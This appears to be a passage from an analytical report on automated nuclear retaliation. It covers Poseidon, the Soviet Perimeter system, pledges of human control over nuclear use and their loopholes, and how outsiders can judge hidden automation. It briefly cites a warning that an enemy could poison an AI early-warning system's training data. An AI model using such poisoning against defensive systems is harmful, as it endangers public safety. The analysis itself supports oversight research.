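As of late October 2026, Russia had not deployed Poseidon. In July, the state news agency RIA Novosti quoted Putin as saying that the torpedo was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty. The head of the navy, Alexander Moiseev, said in a programme reported by Lenta.ru that the fleet already had a submarine to carry it. He presumably meant Belgorod, the test submarine, because Khabarovsk had not yet sailed. Experts who spoke to Izvestia in October thought that tests were continuing from Belgorod, that the navy would receive Khabarovsk in one or two years, and that the first torpedoes would go on duty before 2030.

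### Who would start the torpedo

In these accounts, people decide when to use Poseidon. Putin described a launch from a submarine, whose crew would act on orders. Leonkov said that each torpedo could have its own target and that Russia would use them after its other strategic weapons had struck, so somebody would have to judge when that had happened. After launch, the torpedo would steer itself, as a ballistic missile does.

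Boltenkov's version comes closer to an automatic weapon. He suggested that a Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and "come to life" when it received a signal. The torpedo would still need that order, so a broken communications link would prevent a strike.

Getting a signal to it would be difficult, though, because seawater absorbs radio waves. The very low frequencies that navies commonly use to reach submarines penetrate only a few tens of metres. A torpedo a kilometre down would have to raise an antenna, come up at set times or listen for sound signals from a beacon. If Russian planners doubted that an order would get through, they might instead be tempted to have the torpedo leave when a regular "wait" message stopped arriving.

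That would be automatic mode in the full sense. It would be more dangerous than the timer Soviet planners reportedly dropped, because a vehicle in deep water routinely loses contact. Neither Boltenkov nor Leonkov proposed anything like it.

A more plausible danger is that leaders might send torpedoes towards their targets early in a crisis, intending to recall them if it passed. People would have made the decision, but possibly days before the explosion, and the strike would go ahead if the recall message failed to arrive. Leonkov said that it was impossible to cancel a Poseidon strike. He probably meant that the enemy could not stop it, since he went on to say that enemy defences would detect the torpedo too late, but Russia might be unable to stop it either.

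Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, but it lands before much can change. A torpedo that travels for four days might still arrive after the governments had agreed to a ceasefire. Poseidon could therefore resemble Kahn's machine in that nobody can stop it, without having the automatic trigger.

The submarine plans suggest that Russia does not intend to leave the torpedoes waiting alone in the ocean. Izvestia's experts expected Russia to build more submarines to carry them because at least one would have to be on duty at sea at all times. Continuous patrols would be much less necessary if the torpedoes could wait by themselves for months. A navy would also have good reason not to leave a reactor and a nuclear warhead unattended where an enemy might find them.

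The order to the submarine could in principle come from a machine. If Russia switched the command post at Kosvinsky Kamen to automatic mode, its signal might reach both the missile silos and a submarine carrying Poseidons. But the automation would then be in the command post, and the type of weapon would make no difference.

### How an autonomous torpedo became a doomsday machine

Nilsen explains that Poseidon is called a "doomsday" weapon because Russia would use it after the first exchange of warheads. The label therefore refers to timing, but a reader who knows the term from *Dr. Strangelove* will naturally assume that Poseidon would retaliate automatically.

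Reuters called Poseidon an "autonomous" torpedo, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta called it "robotised". Rediff's *Russia tests nuclear-powered submersible drone with unlimited range* (2025), an Indian news report, called it an "automatic unmanned submersible vehicle". All three words fit a vehicle that steers without a crew, but next to "doomsday" they seem to mean that the launch is automatic too.

Official claims of certainty may have added to the confusion. Putin spoke of guaranteed unacceptable damage, and Alexander Stepanov, a Russian security expert quoted by Lenta.ru, spoke of a "guaranteed response" to any aggressor. Both could simply have meant that defences would not stop the torpedo, but to someone who has heard of the Dead Hand, a guaranteed response sounds like one that needs no human order.

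In August 2026, a blog on the website of the Russian newspaper Zavtra promised to explain how Khabarovsk was connected with the "doomsday radio station", a popular name for a Russian military shortwave station that enthusiasts often link to Perimeter. The torpedo, the radio station and the backup command system ended up in the same story because they share a nickname.

The blog also said that foreign specialist sites had reported the submarine's first voyage, although Russian blogs had covered it too. Vesti attributed the news, and a claim that Poseidon could cause a radioactive tsunami, to Military Watch Magazine. It also misreported the first voyage as the day the submarine entered the water. The 2015 slide gave contamination as the purpose and did not mention a tsunami.

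Three weeks earlier, Rossiyskaya Gazeta and Vesti had both reported that the British tabloid Daily Express regarded Putin's latest remarks about Poseidon as a warning to the West. As with Khalin's sentence about Perimeter, Russian readers were getting a Russian claim through a foreign source, this time with evidence that it had caused alarm abroad.

### Whom the publicity was for

Putin's words are the best evidence that he was addressing Washington. He introduced the 2018 weapons as an answer to American missile defences, complained that nobody had wanted to listen to Russia before, and said, "So listen now." The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Unveils Array of Nuclear ‘Super Weapons’ Aimed at US* (2018) describes animations of missiles flying over the Atlantic towards the United States.

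The timing of the 2025 announcement is also consistent with its being aimed at an American audience. Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* notes that it followed the Burevestnik test, a nuclear launch drill and a hardening of Donald Trump's stance on Russia. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) interprets the announcement as a message that Russia would not soften its demands on Ukraine.

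The New Times' *Vladimir Putin announced a new weapons complex* (2025) pointed out that Burevestnik had not drawn the reaction Putin wanted from the United States. That might explain why he announced the Poseidon test so quickly, but it can hardly explain the test itself, which took place two days after he spoke about Burevestnik and must have taken more than two days to prepare.

Putin also had a Russian audience in mind. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* argues that he aimed the 2018 speech mainly at voters, who would go to the polls on 18 March, because he could offer little to improve their lives. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Weapons and Economic Woes* (2018) reported that observers had expected a campaign speech, but not nearly thirty minutes on nuclear weapons. In 2025 he announced the test to wounded soldiers over tea, and his spokesman told TASS that the soldiers would naturally be interested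 in the country's security. The setting suited a patriotic broadcast, but Putin knew that foreign journalists would report the announcement within hours.

There is less evidence that anyone used the publicity to win money for the project. The 2015 slide looks like part of an internal briefing, and officials at such a briefing would have had some influence over spending. A programme whose submarine is at least six years late also needs political support. But Russia had been paying for that submarine since 2014, before the public had heard of the torpedo, so its backers had evidently secured funding without publicity.

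## Hidden automation and pledges of human control

Russia advertised Poseidon for years before the torpedo was ready. The Soviet Union, by contrast, put Perimeter on combat duty without telling the Americans, even though knowing about it might have deterred them. Most outsiders first heard of the system from Blair in 1993, and Russia officially confirmed it only in 2011. A state can therefore hide automation as well as exaggerate it. Since 2022 several nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, but the wording of these promises allows a good deal of hidden automation.

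### Why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret

Deterrence depends on what the attacker expects, so Perimeter could not discourage an American planner who had never heard of it from trying to kill the Soviet leaders. Even without knowing about Perimeter, no planner could be sure that such a strike would prevent every Soviet missile launch. But knowing about this backup would have given the Americans a stronger reason to doubt it.

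Yarynich thought the Soviet Union had built Perimeter for the benefit of its own leaders, who could unlock it and wait instead of firing on a doubtful warning. The 2009 Wired article about him described this as a way for the Soviets to deter themselves. That probably overstates how tempted they were to fire on a warning. If Podvig is right that Soviet plans already required leaders to wait for nuclear explosions, Perimeter mainly made that policy easier to keep. The need to reassure Soviet leaders doesn't explain the secrecy, because Perimeter would have reassured them just as much if Washington had known about it.

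Secrecy may instead have protected the system from attack. American intelligence tracked the test flights of November 1984 without recognising their purpose. If American planners had understood the tests, they could have aimed at the command rockets' silos first or prepared to jam their signals. The United States did have a secret programme in the 1980s, Canopy Wing, for disrupting Soviet military communications. Even so, the Soviet Union could have announced that it had a backup while hiding the locations and radio frequencies, much as navies admit to having submarines without disclosing where they are.

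The least flattering explanation for Perimeter's secrecy is that Soviet officials kept secrets out of habit, and there is good evidence that they did. In *Cold Dawn* (1973), a history of the first strategic arms talks, John Newhouse recounts that a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. Officials this secretive needed no special reason to hide Perimeter. Yet the same state drove its missiles through Red Square for foreigners to photograph, and was much more willing to show its weapons than to explain who could fire them.

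The United States behaved similarly. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and the government did not release the documents until the 1990s. During the 1964 election Lyndon Johnson attacked his opponent, Barry Goldwater, for wanting to give commanders such authority, although some already had it. Moscow would have had more reason to fear retaliation if it had known this, but the news would also have alarmed American voters and allies. Soviet leaders also had a public image to protect, having promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

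### When it pays to reveal a capability

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the American political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long offer a general theory of when states reveal military capabilities and when they hide them. Revealing a capability can help to deter an adversary, but it also lets the adversary look for a countermeasure. A state therefore has most reason to hide a capability that is easy for the adversary to counter and hard for the state to replace. The US Navy, for example, could follow Soviet submarines by their noise, and the Soviet Union built quieter ones after learning from its spies how well this worked.

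Some invented numbers show how the theory applies to Perimeter. Suppose the Americans think there is a 50 percent chance that the Soviet Union would retaliate after losing its leaders, and Perimeter secretly raises the true chance to 90 percent. If the Soviet Union says nothing, the Americans act on their 50 percent estimate. If it reveals Perimeter and they find a countermeasure that works half the time, the true chance falls to 70 percent, and the Americans know it. Revealing the system therefore deters better, even though the Americans can partly counter it. But if war came anyway, keeping the secret would have left the Soviet Union more likely to retaliate.

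This makes the first two explanations stronger together than either is alone. Soviet leaders should have revealed Perimeter if they mainly wanted to deter the Americans, but if they mainly wanted to be certain of revenge, as Yarynich believed, they had good reason to keep it secret, because secrecy protected the 90 percent. There is no known record of Soviet officials making this calculation, so habit may still have been the main reason for the secrecy.

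Belyakov proposed notifying the adversary when the top command switched on an automatic system. This would have kept the system secret until a crisis, leaving the Americans little time to develop a countermeasure. But they would have had to believe in a machine they had never heard of, just when the Soviet Union had the most reason to falsely claim to have one.

Governments today have similar reasons to hide automation in their warning systems, because an adversary who knew how the software recognised an attack could try to fool it. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, warned in January 2026 that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train such a system so that it ignored particular threats, and that the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Automation also looks bad, and according to Shanahan, the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.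 A state that has promised human control has even more to lose by admitting to automation.

### The promises of 2022 and 2024

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, believes this was the first such promise by any of the five officially recognised nuclear powers. Chris McGuire, who was involved in the policy, recalled that when he suggested such a statement in 2021, Defense Department officials found it odd and asked why anyone would let AI decide on nuclear use. He thinks it got into the review almost because the officials had bigger things to worry about.

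In the same year, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the UN promising "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. That makes the promise broader, since it applies to a simple sensor wired to a switch as much as to a neural network. The US State Department put nearly the same wording into its first draft of an international declaration on military AI, but the final version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

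The understanding between the United States and China is much narrower. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. Vaddi counted this as a success because it showed that they had the same intent, though he would not call the understanding an agreement.

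### Who voted against human control

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution proposed by Mexico. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

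None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The result was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Russia, North Korea, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Russia explained its position in advance, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called the resolution premature but did not defend automatic launch. He wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the resolution's subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. He also argued that countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently.

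Russia's point about definitions is correct, though it is also convenient for Russia. Switzerland voted for the resolution but made a related complaint at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), saying that the text did not deal with the specifics of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. Russia could have addressed the problem by stating what human control meant in its own forces, but it urged other countries to vote against the resolution instead.

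North Korea gave no reason for its vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list North Korea among the countries that explained their votes on this resolution, although North Korea did explain its vote on the nuclear test ban. The resolution mentions earlier declarations of human control by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia or North Korea. North Korea's best-known statement on the subject is still its 2022 law.

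But a vote against the resolution is poor evidence of hidden automation. The United States, Britain and France had already promised much the same thing, and according to RSIS they objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in command systems. Some opponents also disliked using the General Assembly as the forum, and eight countries voted against a paragraph that only put the subject on its agenda for 2026. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024, because it feared a step towards centralised global control of the technology.

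The discussion continued in 2026 without much movement by the nuclear powers. Arms Control Today (2026) reports that many participants in UN talks on military AI in Geneva insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear use. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They explicitly mentioned early-warning systems, which the Assembly's resolution had not. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

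### How a state could keep its promise and still launch mechanically

The promises cover different parts of a launch:

| Statement | What humans must control | Assessment of warning | Transmission and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute the president's decision | Included if "critical" | Included if "critical" |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | The same kinds of action, for all three governments | Included if "critical" | Included if "critical" |
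| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Left out | Left out |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Not named | Included |

The American and Chinese wording allows a machine to assess the warning that prompts the decision and to transmit the order that follows. Soviet practice as Podvig reconstructs it, including the use of crewless silos, would have met this standard.

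The 2022 wording covers more, but each government can decide which actions are critical and how much human involvement is enough. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as a ban on AI in nuclear command. He expects AI to be used throughout the system and to greatly improve early warning. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, where it helps to interpret large amounts of data. This use is compatible with the promise as McGuire reads it.

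Leaders may not know how much a machine has contributed to a decision. Shanahan notes that intelligence and conventional weapon systems outside the formal nuclear command also shape what leaders believe in a crisis. An AI system could misjudge an enemy's movements, and its error could reach the president in an ordinary briefing. The 2022 promise arguably covers such a system because the system informs the decision, but a president who doesn't know about it can hardly control it.

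Lack of time can also turn a decision into a formality. Chatham House warns that people may have too little time or information to challenge a neural network, whose reasoning is hard to follow. It cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, had too little time to verify the system's recommendations. A nuclear warning system would be especially hard to trust because there is so little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. If a leader had five minutes to respond to a screen showing a confirmed attack, the government would still have kept its pledge of human control, because the leader would make the decision.

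The most useful loophole is that none of these statements specifies when a human must decide. Leaders who switched on an automatic mode early in a crisis could claim that they had decided then to launch if certain conditions were met. Kim could make the same claim about a plan he had approved years earlier. A government could also supply the "involvement" without any judgement by adding an officer who must turn a key whenever a light comes on. By the same logic, even Kahn's doomsday machine would count as being under human control, though a government would find that hard to defend.

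The promises are weakest after the first nuclear explosion, which is when a Dead Hand would operate. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects "all bets are off" after that, and AI might make some decisions about further use. Vaddi imagines that, perhaps thirty years from now, a president might approve one general strike option and leave autonomous weapons to attack individual targets. Someone who accepted both views could support human control over starting a nuclear war and still allow a machine to retaliate.

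To close these gaps, a state would have to promise that a person would decide after the alarm, with the authority to refuse and enough independent information to do so. The United States could promise a human decision after the alarm without changing who gives the order, but promising independent information would limit how far it could automate its warning system. Russia would have to give up the automatic mode that Khalin described, or at least promise never to switch it on.

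## How outsiders can judge automation in a closed state

If Russia promised never to switch on its automatic mode, foreigners would find it very hard to tell whether it had kept its word. Satellites can photograph a bunker's entrances and radars can track a command rocket, but neither can show whether a command post needs an officer to turn the key or runs automatically. That difference may depend on a single switch or a line of code.

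A government could settle the question by letting foreigners examine its equipment and software, but it has good reason to refuse. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that states are very unlikely to share the source code of such a system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Revealing the conditions for retaliation could also help an enemy prevent it. For example, an attacker who knew that a post would act only after losing contact with Moscow could try to fake a working line.

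Outsiders have only fragmentary evidence, and they often disagree because they are answering different questions: whether the equipment exists, whether it can run without people, and whether its owners run it that way. Podvig separated these questions when he wrote that the rebuilding of Kosvinsky Kamen had probably expanded the command post's capabilities but that nothing suggested that its function had changed.

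A state can decide on a capability years before it has the equipment or includes it in its plans. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis that draws on Hines's interviews with Soviet officials, traces how the Soviet Union came to plan for launching while under attack. Its leaders accepted the idea in principle in 1969, but their command and launch equipment could not carry it out until 1979. The option apparently did not enter the formal launch plans until 1981 or later. During the ten years before the equipment was ready, an accurate spy report of the 1969 decision could have led a foreign government to believe that the Soviet Union already had the capability.

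### What each kind of evidence can establish

Flight tests are good evidence that command rockets exist, provided the observers understand what they are watching. In November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, the first of which radioed a launch order to the second. To identify the first as a command rocket, analysts would have had to intercept that order and recognise it. Even then, they would not have learned what would make the first rocket take off in a war. Satellites would not detect a test of an automatic trigger, because engineers can do it indoors by feeding false readings into the trigger's circuits.

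Construction and procurement records have a similar limit. According to Danwatch, Western intelligence services had known about the mountain since the Cold War and watched it for activity, so the purchase orders mainly revealed the scale of the rebuilding. An order for cable does not show whether a person or a machine would launch the missiles. A contract for the control software might, but officials are less likely to include one in an open tender by mistake.

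Exercises can reveal more, because people act out the procedure. In 1972 the military briefed Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, on a simulated American first strike that had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity. He then had to press a real button to order retaliation. General Danilevich, who was there, told Hines that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders took part in no further nuclear exercises up to 1990.

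Hines points out that American analysts may have known that a major exercise took place but could not have known about Brezhnev's reaction. That reaction was the most important detail for judging automation, because a leader who can hardly press a button in an exercise may not press it in a war. North Korea publicises its drills, so foreigners learn more about them, but they learn only what the state chooses to release.

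Intercepted communications can reveal what leaders think of a weapon or of one another. Around 1970, American listeners in Moscow picked up the radio-telephone calls that Soviet leaders made from their limousines, an operation that a newspaper columnist disclosed in 1971. Such calls are much less likely to reveal whether a command post is in automatic mode, because the signal from a sensor to a launch circuit in the same bunker travels by wire. Messages sent during an exercise would be more useful. If they showed that every post waited for a human reply before passing on an order, people were probably part of the procedure, at least in that exercise.

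Former insiders can describe what happens inside the bunker. Yarynich's 2003 book, for example, describes thirty command centres receiving a mistaken order and nearly all of them ignoring it, which no satellite could have seen. But a memoir or a defector's account is current only up to the day its source lost access, and secrecy rules may have kept the source from seeing more than his own part of the system.

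Memory and nerves also affect testimony. Many of the Soviet witnesses Hines and colleagues interviewed disliked tape recorders, especially in 1989 and 1990, when several still doubted that the Cold War was over. The interviewers returned to some of the best-informed witnesses several times over three or four years. Four people whom Hines had interviewed or hoped to interview died during the research, some by suicide.

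Even so, according to Burr and Savranskaya, the interviewers thought testimony was better than written records in one respect, because files rarely record why officials made a decision. If Soviet generals rejected an automatic trigger because it might start a war by accident, their successors may well object too, but if the reason was poor sensors, better ones could change the answer.

A technical article can address the second question directly, as Khalin's did in stating that the rebuilt post could work in either mode. An engineer ought to know what his equipment can do, but he may never learn how the General Staff sets it. Internal documents are the best evidence of actual practice, because officials writing to colleagues have less reason to impress foreigners. Belyakov's complaint is the closest example for Perimeter, though it covers only 1985 and comes from an official outside the armed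 forces. A current order setting the mode would be far better evidence, but no outsider has published one.

Official statements are most useful when they confirm something modest. Karakayev's 2011 acknowledgement was enough to establish that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Boasts about what a system can do deserve less trust. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that in the 1970s the Soviet military deliberately led American planners to believe that its nuclear weapons and other technology were more advanced than they were. An admission that an automatic system had failed a test would be easier to believe, because the government would gain little by inventing it.

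The table gives a rough judgement of how much each instance can contribute to each question.

| Evidence | Instance | Does the equipment exist? | Can it run without people? | Do its owners run it that way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight test | Command rocket, 1984 | Strong | Very weak | None |
| Exercise | Brezhnev's button, 1972 | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Construction and purchases | Kosvinsky Kamen, 2018–2024 | Strong | Weak | None |
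| Intercepted communications | Soviet leaders' car telephones | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Memoir | Yarynich's book, 2003 | Strong | Fair | Fair, for his years of service |
| Technical article | Khalin, 2026 | Strong | Fair | Weak |
| Internal document | Belyakov, 1985 | Fair | Fair | Strong, for 1985 |
| Official statement | Karakayev, 2011 | Strong | Weak | Weak |

### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' rule is a way to combine such fragments without giving any of them too much weight. It starts with a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing the evidence, expressed as odds. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Evidence equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

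Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has an automatic launch capability, and a 2 percent chance that it keeps such a system switched on in peacetime. The analyst then learns of a public claim, a bunker upgrade and an article by one of the designers.

| Evidence | Ratio for "the capability exists" | Probability so far | Ratio for "it is on in peacetime" | Probability so far |
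|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 10% | | 2% |
| Public claim | 1.2 | 11.8% | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| Bunker upgrade | 1.5 | 16.7% | 1.1 | 2.4% |
| Designer's article | 3 | 37.5% | 1.2 | 2.9% |

For the capability, a prior of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying 1/9 by 1.2, 1.5 and 3 gives odds of 0.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.6/1.6, or about 38 percent. For peacetime operation, a prior of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying 2/98 by 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 gives odds of about 0.03 to 1, which is a probability of about 3 percent.

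The public claim gets a low ratio because a state might make it even if it were false. The upgrade's ratio is only slightly higher because a state that relied entirely on officers would also repair an old bunker. The designer's article is the strongest evidence because he had direct knowledge, though a ratio of 3 still allows for exaggeration. None of the three is strong evidence of what happens on an ordinary day in peacetime.

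Two careful people could read the same article by Khalin and still disagree widely, because the prior matters as much as the evidence. Someone who accepted Podvig's view that the Soviet Union already had an automatic mode might start at 50 percent for the capability, and the same three ratios would then raise that to 84 percent.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent. When Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported Perimeter's automatic retaliation as a fact, it was repeating a story that came partly from Khalin. An analyst who counted this as a second designer's article, with another ratio of 3, would move from 38 to 64 percent without learning anything new.

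The two estimates in the example are also connected, because a system cannot be on unless it exists. At the start, the analyst thought that one in five states with the capability would keep it on in peacetime. If the new evidence had no bearing on how such a state runs its system, the estimate for peacetime operation should have risen from 2 percent to 7.5 percent, a fifth of 37.5. The lower figure of 3 percent makes sense only if the evidence makes a state with the capability less likely to keep it on in peacetime. It may do so here, since Khalin described a choice of modes that the leaders would make, but the analyst should state that assumption.

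If an authentic order to keep the automatic mode on were 50 times as likely to turn up when the system was on as when it was off, finding one would raise the estimate from 3 to about 60 percent. More reports about concrete would hardly change the estimate.

### Motives as evidence

Outsiders can also ask whether a state has reason to automate, starting with the quality of its warning sensors. Hines thought the Soviet work on a Dead Hand suggested that the General Staff did not trust its sensors to report an attack in time. General Korobushin had put the available warning at 14 minutes. A state in that position has good reason to want a system that can retaliate after its leaders are dead. But poor sensors also make an automatic system more dangerous, particularly one that reacts to incoming missiles instead of explosions. Weak sensors are therefore better evidence that a state wants a backup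 system than that it would let a machine control that system.

A leader's trust in his officers is just as hard to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim of automation may be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his military. Such a leader might prefer a machine to a general with authority to launch. But they also note that leaders dislike giving up personal control, and a distrustful leader would still need officers and engineers to maintain the machine.

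In the Soviet case, it may have been the generals who distrusted the political leaders. Hines inferred from his interviews that the General Staff was not certain the leaders could decide to launch in the few minutes available. A Dead Hand would have made their task easier, because they would only have had to activate it. This is only Hines's interpretation, but Brezhnev's behaviour in 1972 makes it believable. An analyst who looked only for a dictator afraid of his generals would have missed this possibility.

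The layout of a command network offers another hint. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider explains that a network with a few large hubs and few routes between them is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker can cripple it by hitting a small number of points. A state with such a network has more reason to fear losing control of its weapons. It could respond by automating, but it could also delegate authority or build more links, as the Soviet Union did when it added reserve posts and radio channels.

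War games give some idea of which response people choose. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game in which 580 players, in 115 teams of four to six, played a government in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. Players took roles such as head of state and defence minister. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

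The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that the enemy could probably use a cyberattack to stop them from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Other teams learned that they could do the same to the enemy, some learned both, and a control group learned neither. The teams then wrote plans and answered survey questions.

Players did not rush to launch nuclear weapons when their command system was threatened. No team launched one in the first scenario, and only 9 percent did in the second, none of them from the group given the vulnerability alone. In the first scenario, 60 percent of the players in that group said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. But many teams tried to get around the vulnerability by delegating launch authority or automating the launch. One planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another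 would have protected its command system by taking it to "an autonomous level".

The players' plans also show how hard it is to judge such decisions from outside. One team authorised lower commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy so. Another planned to "announce" that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own authority, even if the country merely lost the war. That team put the word in quotation marks, which may mean it was planning a bluff, but the enemy would have heard much the same message from both teams.

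Schneider and colleagues quote only a handful of these plans, so the game is weak evidence of how often governments would automate. Only 16 percent of the players described themselves as nuclear experts, 71 percent were American, and no opposing team reacted to their moves. The researchers deliberately made the cyber threat more severe than a real one would probably be. Nobody had to build the automatic system, pay for it or live with the risk of an accident. The game suggests that ordinary planners can find automation attractive when they fear losing control of their forces. That is a reason not to set the prior probability of automation at zero, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Russia or North Korea has automated.

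### How American analysts went wrong

American intelligence had several years to discover Perimeter before the Soviet Union collapsed, but it apparently did not understand the purpose of the 1984 tests. Perimeter went on combat duty during the period covered by the US intelligence estimate for 1984–85, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*. The estimate acknowledged that American analysts generally did not know how the Soviets would evaluate their own capabilities.

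The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the 2009 Wired article about Perimeter, told KPBS (2009) that George Shultz, secretary of state when the system entered service, had not been informed of it. This is weaker evidence of an intelligence failure than it seems, because agencies don't tell a secretary of state everything they know, and because Thompson was mainly asking why the Soviet Union had kept quiet about the system.

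James Woolsey's disbelief is more puzzling because he was director of the CIA in October 1993, when Blair published his article citing American officials. Woolsey may have forgotten or dismissed the article. He may also have been discreet, since ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* noted in 2009 that senior officials in both countries were still reluctant to discuss Perimeter. The agencies may have known more by 1991 than they have released, but there is little sign that they told the senior officials who would have had to act on it in a crisis.

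The Pentagon study by Hines and colleagues, which the contractor BDM produced, found that American analysts understood the basics of Soviet nuclear doctrine but overestimated Soviet aggressiveness more often than they underestimated it. They also missed how much power the defence industry had over weapons programmes. Factories often built more missiles than the armed forces had asked for, and the Americans mistook the surplus for evidence of the generals' plans.

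An analyst who assumed that Soviet weapons always followed a military plan could have made the same mistake with the automatic trigger, taking its design as evidence that the generals intended to use it. Surikov said the chief of the General Staff had rejected it. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not fully convinced by its account of the industry, but the case of the trigger doesn't depend on the whole theory being right.

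In his thesis, Hines drew on his years as a government analyst to explain such errors. Some of his colleagues assumed that the Soviet leadership was always united, so they picked the statements that suited them and dismissed the rest as propaganda. In the early 1980s, some also quoted Soviet texts from the 1950s and 1960s as if nothing had changed. People who use Korobushin's 1992 interview to describe a command post rebuilt after 2018 make the same error.

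Hines also found that Americans used the Soviet Union to argue about their own strategy. Those who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war described the Soviets as already doing so, and one senior strategist admitted to him that frustration with American policy had encouraged this. Some American writers now have a similar incentive to describe Russia's dead hand as automatic, because that makes their case for an American one sound stronger.

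Hines included himself in this criticism. In the early 1980s, while trying to persuade colleagues that the Soviets were not eager to use nuclear weapons, he overstated their readiness to attack with conventional forces. Some officials concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

Access to Soviet witnesses did not remove all the errors either. Hines concluded in 1995 that the Soviet Union had very probably deployed its command missiles by the mid-to-late 1970s. If he meant Perimeter, he was wrong by about six years or more, even though whether the equipment exists is the easiest of the three questions to answer. Kataev had given him the early date, and Hines had no document to check it against.

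Outsiders lacked some facts, but Hines thought that the data they had usually justified at least uncertainty, and that analysts on both sides attacked anyone who pointed out the ambiguities even more fiercely than they attacked each other. An agency should therefore report separate estimates for whether a system exists, what it can do and how its owners run it. A single confident verdict on whether a state "has a Dead Hand" would hide the uncertainty that policymakers most need to know about.

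### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral agreement to ban automated nuclear launch, but concede that checking compliance would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Inspectors could count command rockets, much as they have counted missiles under arms control treaties. But the same rockets can carry an order from a living president or from an officer in a bunker. Banning them would remove a useful backup without preventing a state from automating another channel.

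Inspecting the command posts would be more relevant but much harder to arrange. Inspectors might confirm that a launch circuit had a physical gap that only a person could close, and they could put a seal on it. They would have to do this at every reserve post, including those in aircraft, and trust that nobody had installed a hidden second circuit. The inspection would also show them where to interfere if they wanted to prevent retaliation. Inspecting software would be even less reassuring, because the state could replace it after the inspectors left.

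Governments have accepted an unverifiable promise about nuclear weapons before. In January 1994, the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Neither side could check the other's targeting data, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations with little sacrifice by either side, but no sensible planner could have relied on it in a crisis.

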